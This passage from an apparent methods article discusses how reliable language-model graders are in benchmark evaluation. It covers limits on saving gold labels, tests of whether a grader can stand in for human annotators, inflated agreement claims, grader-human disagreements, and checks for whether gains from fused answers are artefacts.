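Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how many gold labels such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the gold labels and the grader's verdicts. However many grader scores the evaluator adds, *n* gold labels can do the work of at most

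$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only right-or-wrong labels and verdicts, without modelling the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the grader agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. A grader no better than the model therefore saves at most half the labels.

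High agreement with the gold labels doesn't solve this problem. If a model is right on 90 answers out of 100, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time but is useless. A better grader might catch all ten wrong answers but also reject ten right ones. It also agrees 90% of the time, but its ρ² is 0.44, so 100 gold labels combined with its grades would give an estimate as precise as 180 gold labels alone.

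In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a grader could save at most less than half of the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. A grader can save more when judging is much easier than answering. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can save up to three quarters of the labels. Rubrics that supply the right facts, like those in *DRACO*, may make judging easier.

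A model's verdicts probably save fewer human labels when the answers being compared are similar. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were balanced, 100 human votes plus its verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 116 human votes alone. The equivalent would be about 108 at the correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg found for GPT-5.

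### How good are the human labels?

People make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a grader that disagrees with one person's mark isn't necessarily wrong. The Alternative Annotator Test therefore checks whether the grader could replace a member of a human panel. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend using at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

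1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, see whether the grader or that person agrees better with the rest of the panel.
3. Test whether the grader does at least nearly as well overall. The margin is larger when the people are experts, whose time costs more.
4. Repeat for each person. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Six models took the test on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where experts rated summaries. Both tasks are among the closest to benchmark grading. With four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval in smaller samples.

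The original test needs the same people to mark every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human marks per item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, it allows a 10% increase in disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough.

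Passing either test doesn't show that a measured gain is real. In the invented case above, the grader is right on 85% of single answers and 80% of fused ones. It might be an acceptable substitute for a person on both kinds of answer and still produce the false five points. An evaluator could run the test separately on single and fused answers, but both tests allow small losses in agreement by design, and a small difference in agreement between the two kinds of answer is enough to distort a small gain.

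Claims that graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other also need care. Researchers often compare the grader with the median of several human marks, but compare individual people with one another. The median is less noisy than any one person's mark, so it is easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others.

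On a test of code readability, Mistral Large's agreement with the median was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while agreement among the nine human raters was 0.23, so the model appeared to be ahead. With the matched baseline, the human figure rose to 0.40, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Over all items, the best graders from the original studies scored below the matched baseline on all three software benchmarks that He and colleagues examined.

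Graders can also seem superhuman on the items people dispute most, because selecting items for disagreement lowers the human figure but not the grader's. On code summaries that He and colleagues selected because human raters disagreed about them, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the raters was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was about zero. When the researchers put one rater in the grader's place and used the other two to select the contested items, that rater seemed to have a similar lead. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with people no more consistently than the older graders did.

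### Where graders and people part ways

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models with stories by older or less reasoning-focused models from the same companies. Seven readers judged 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. They gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. The grader, an ensemble of model judges, chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. For DeepSeek's two models, it did so in 95% of pairs, while readers gave the reasoning model 42.9% of their votes.

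The researchers had chosen the ensemble because its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of earlier stories. That didn't make it reliable here, perhaps because the new stories were closer in quality. Its preference partly followed sentence length.

The contrast between 98% and 55% overstates the disagreement, since a small but consistent difference in the grader's scores can produce a win in nearly every pair. The readers barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07, and their overall preferences were compatible with no difference in any of the three match-ups. The grader may have detected a real difference that mattered little to readers. Still, a benchmark that reported only the grader's win rate would suggest a huge improvement.

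In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submitted their own data-analysis tasks and voted on pairs of anonymous reports. Three model graders judged 500 of those pairs and agreed with the human vote 66 to 67% of the time. Their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the human ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64.

This time, the people may have been the ones swayed by presentation. They chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, while the graders did so in 56.7%. In 37 pairs, the graders agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these pairs, while the graders chose it in 68 to 78%. The graders decided which report was more correct, so these results don't prove that people were wrong. But someone who wants a quick answer may well miss a faulty statistical test.

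A vote from a typical user is therefore good evidence of what users like but weaker evidence of accuracy. Fused reports could win such votes by including more charts, just as they could get higher scores from a model grader by including more headings.

### Testing fused answers directly

None of the fusion gains described so far was measured by having people compare fused and single answers without knowing which was which. Such a blind comparison is the most useful missing test for open-ended work. The judges would need to be specialists with time to check sources, and to answer separate questions about accuracy and overall preference. The answers should be of similar length, partly because a longer answer might reveal which one is fused.

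The test would also have to be fairly large. If people truly prefer fused answers 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer them 55% of the time, the evaluator needs about 800. Ten raters judging the same 20 pairs would provide less evidence than 200 independent pairs, because their verdicts would depend on the same few answers.

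With less work, an evaluator can check only the parts of a report that have definite answers, such as names, dates and figures. The evaluator should count false claims as well as true ones, because a longer report can contain more of both. This method doesn't measure the quality of the analysis, but it doesn't depend on a grader's taste.

Each of these checks can mislead by itself, so an evaluator learns most by combining several.

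| Check | If the gain is real | If the gain is an artefact | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the grader | The gain shrinks no more than other gaps between systems | The gain shrinks much more than other gaps, or reverses | Both graders may share a bias, or the new one may be too insensitive |
| Measure grader errors in each arm | The gain remains after separate corrections | The grader accepts more wrong answers in the fused arm, and the corrected gain is near zero | A small sample can miss a difference in error rates |
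| Match length | Fused answers still win at equal length | The gain mostly disappears | Shortening can remove useful content |
| Match compute | Fusion still beats one longer run | The longer run does as well, so the gain came from extra work and not from fusion | A poorly chosen limit can cripple the single run |
| Blind human rating | Specialists prefer fused answers and find them more accurate | Specialists see no difference, or find more errors | Raters may reward presentation too |
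| Checkable subset | Fused answers contain more correct facts and no more false ones | The grader's score rises but accuracy doesn't | The checkable parts may not represent the whole task |
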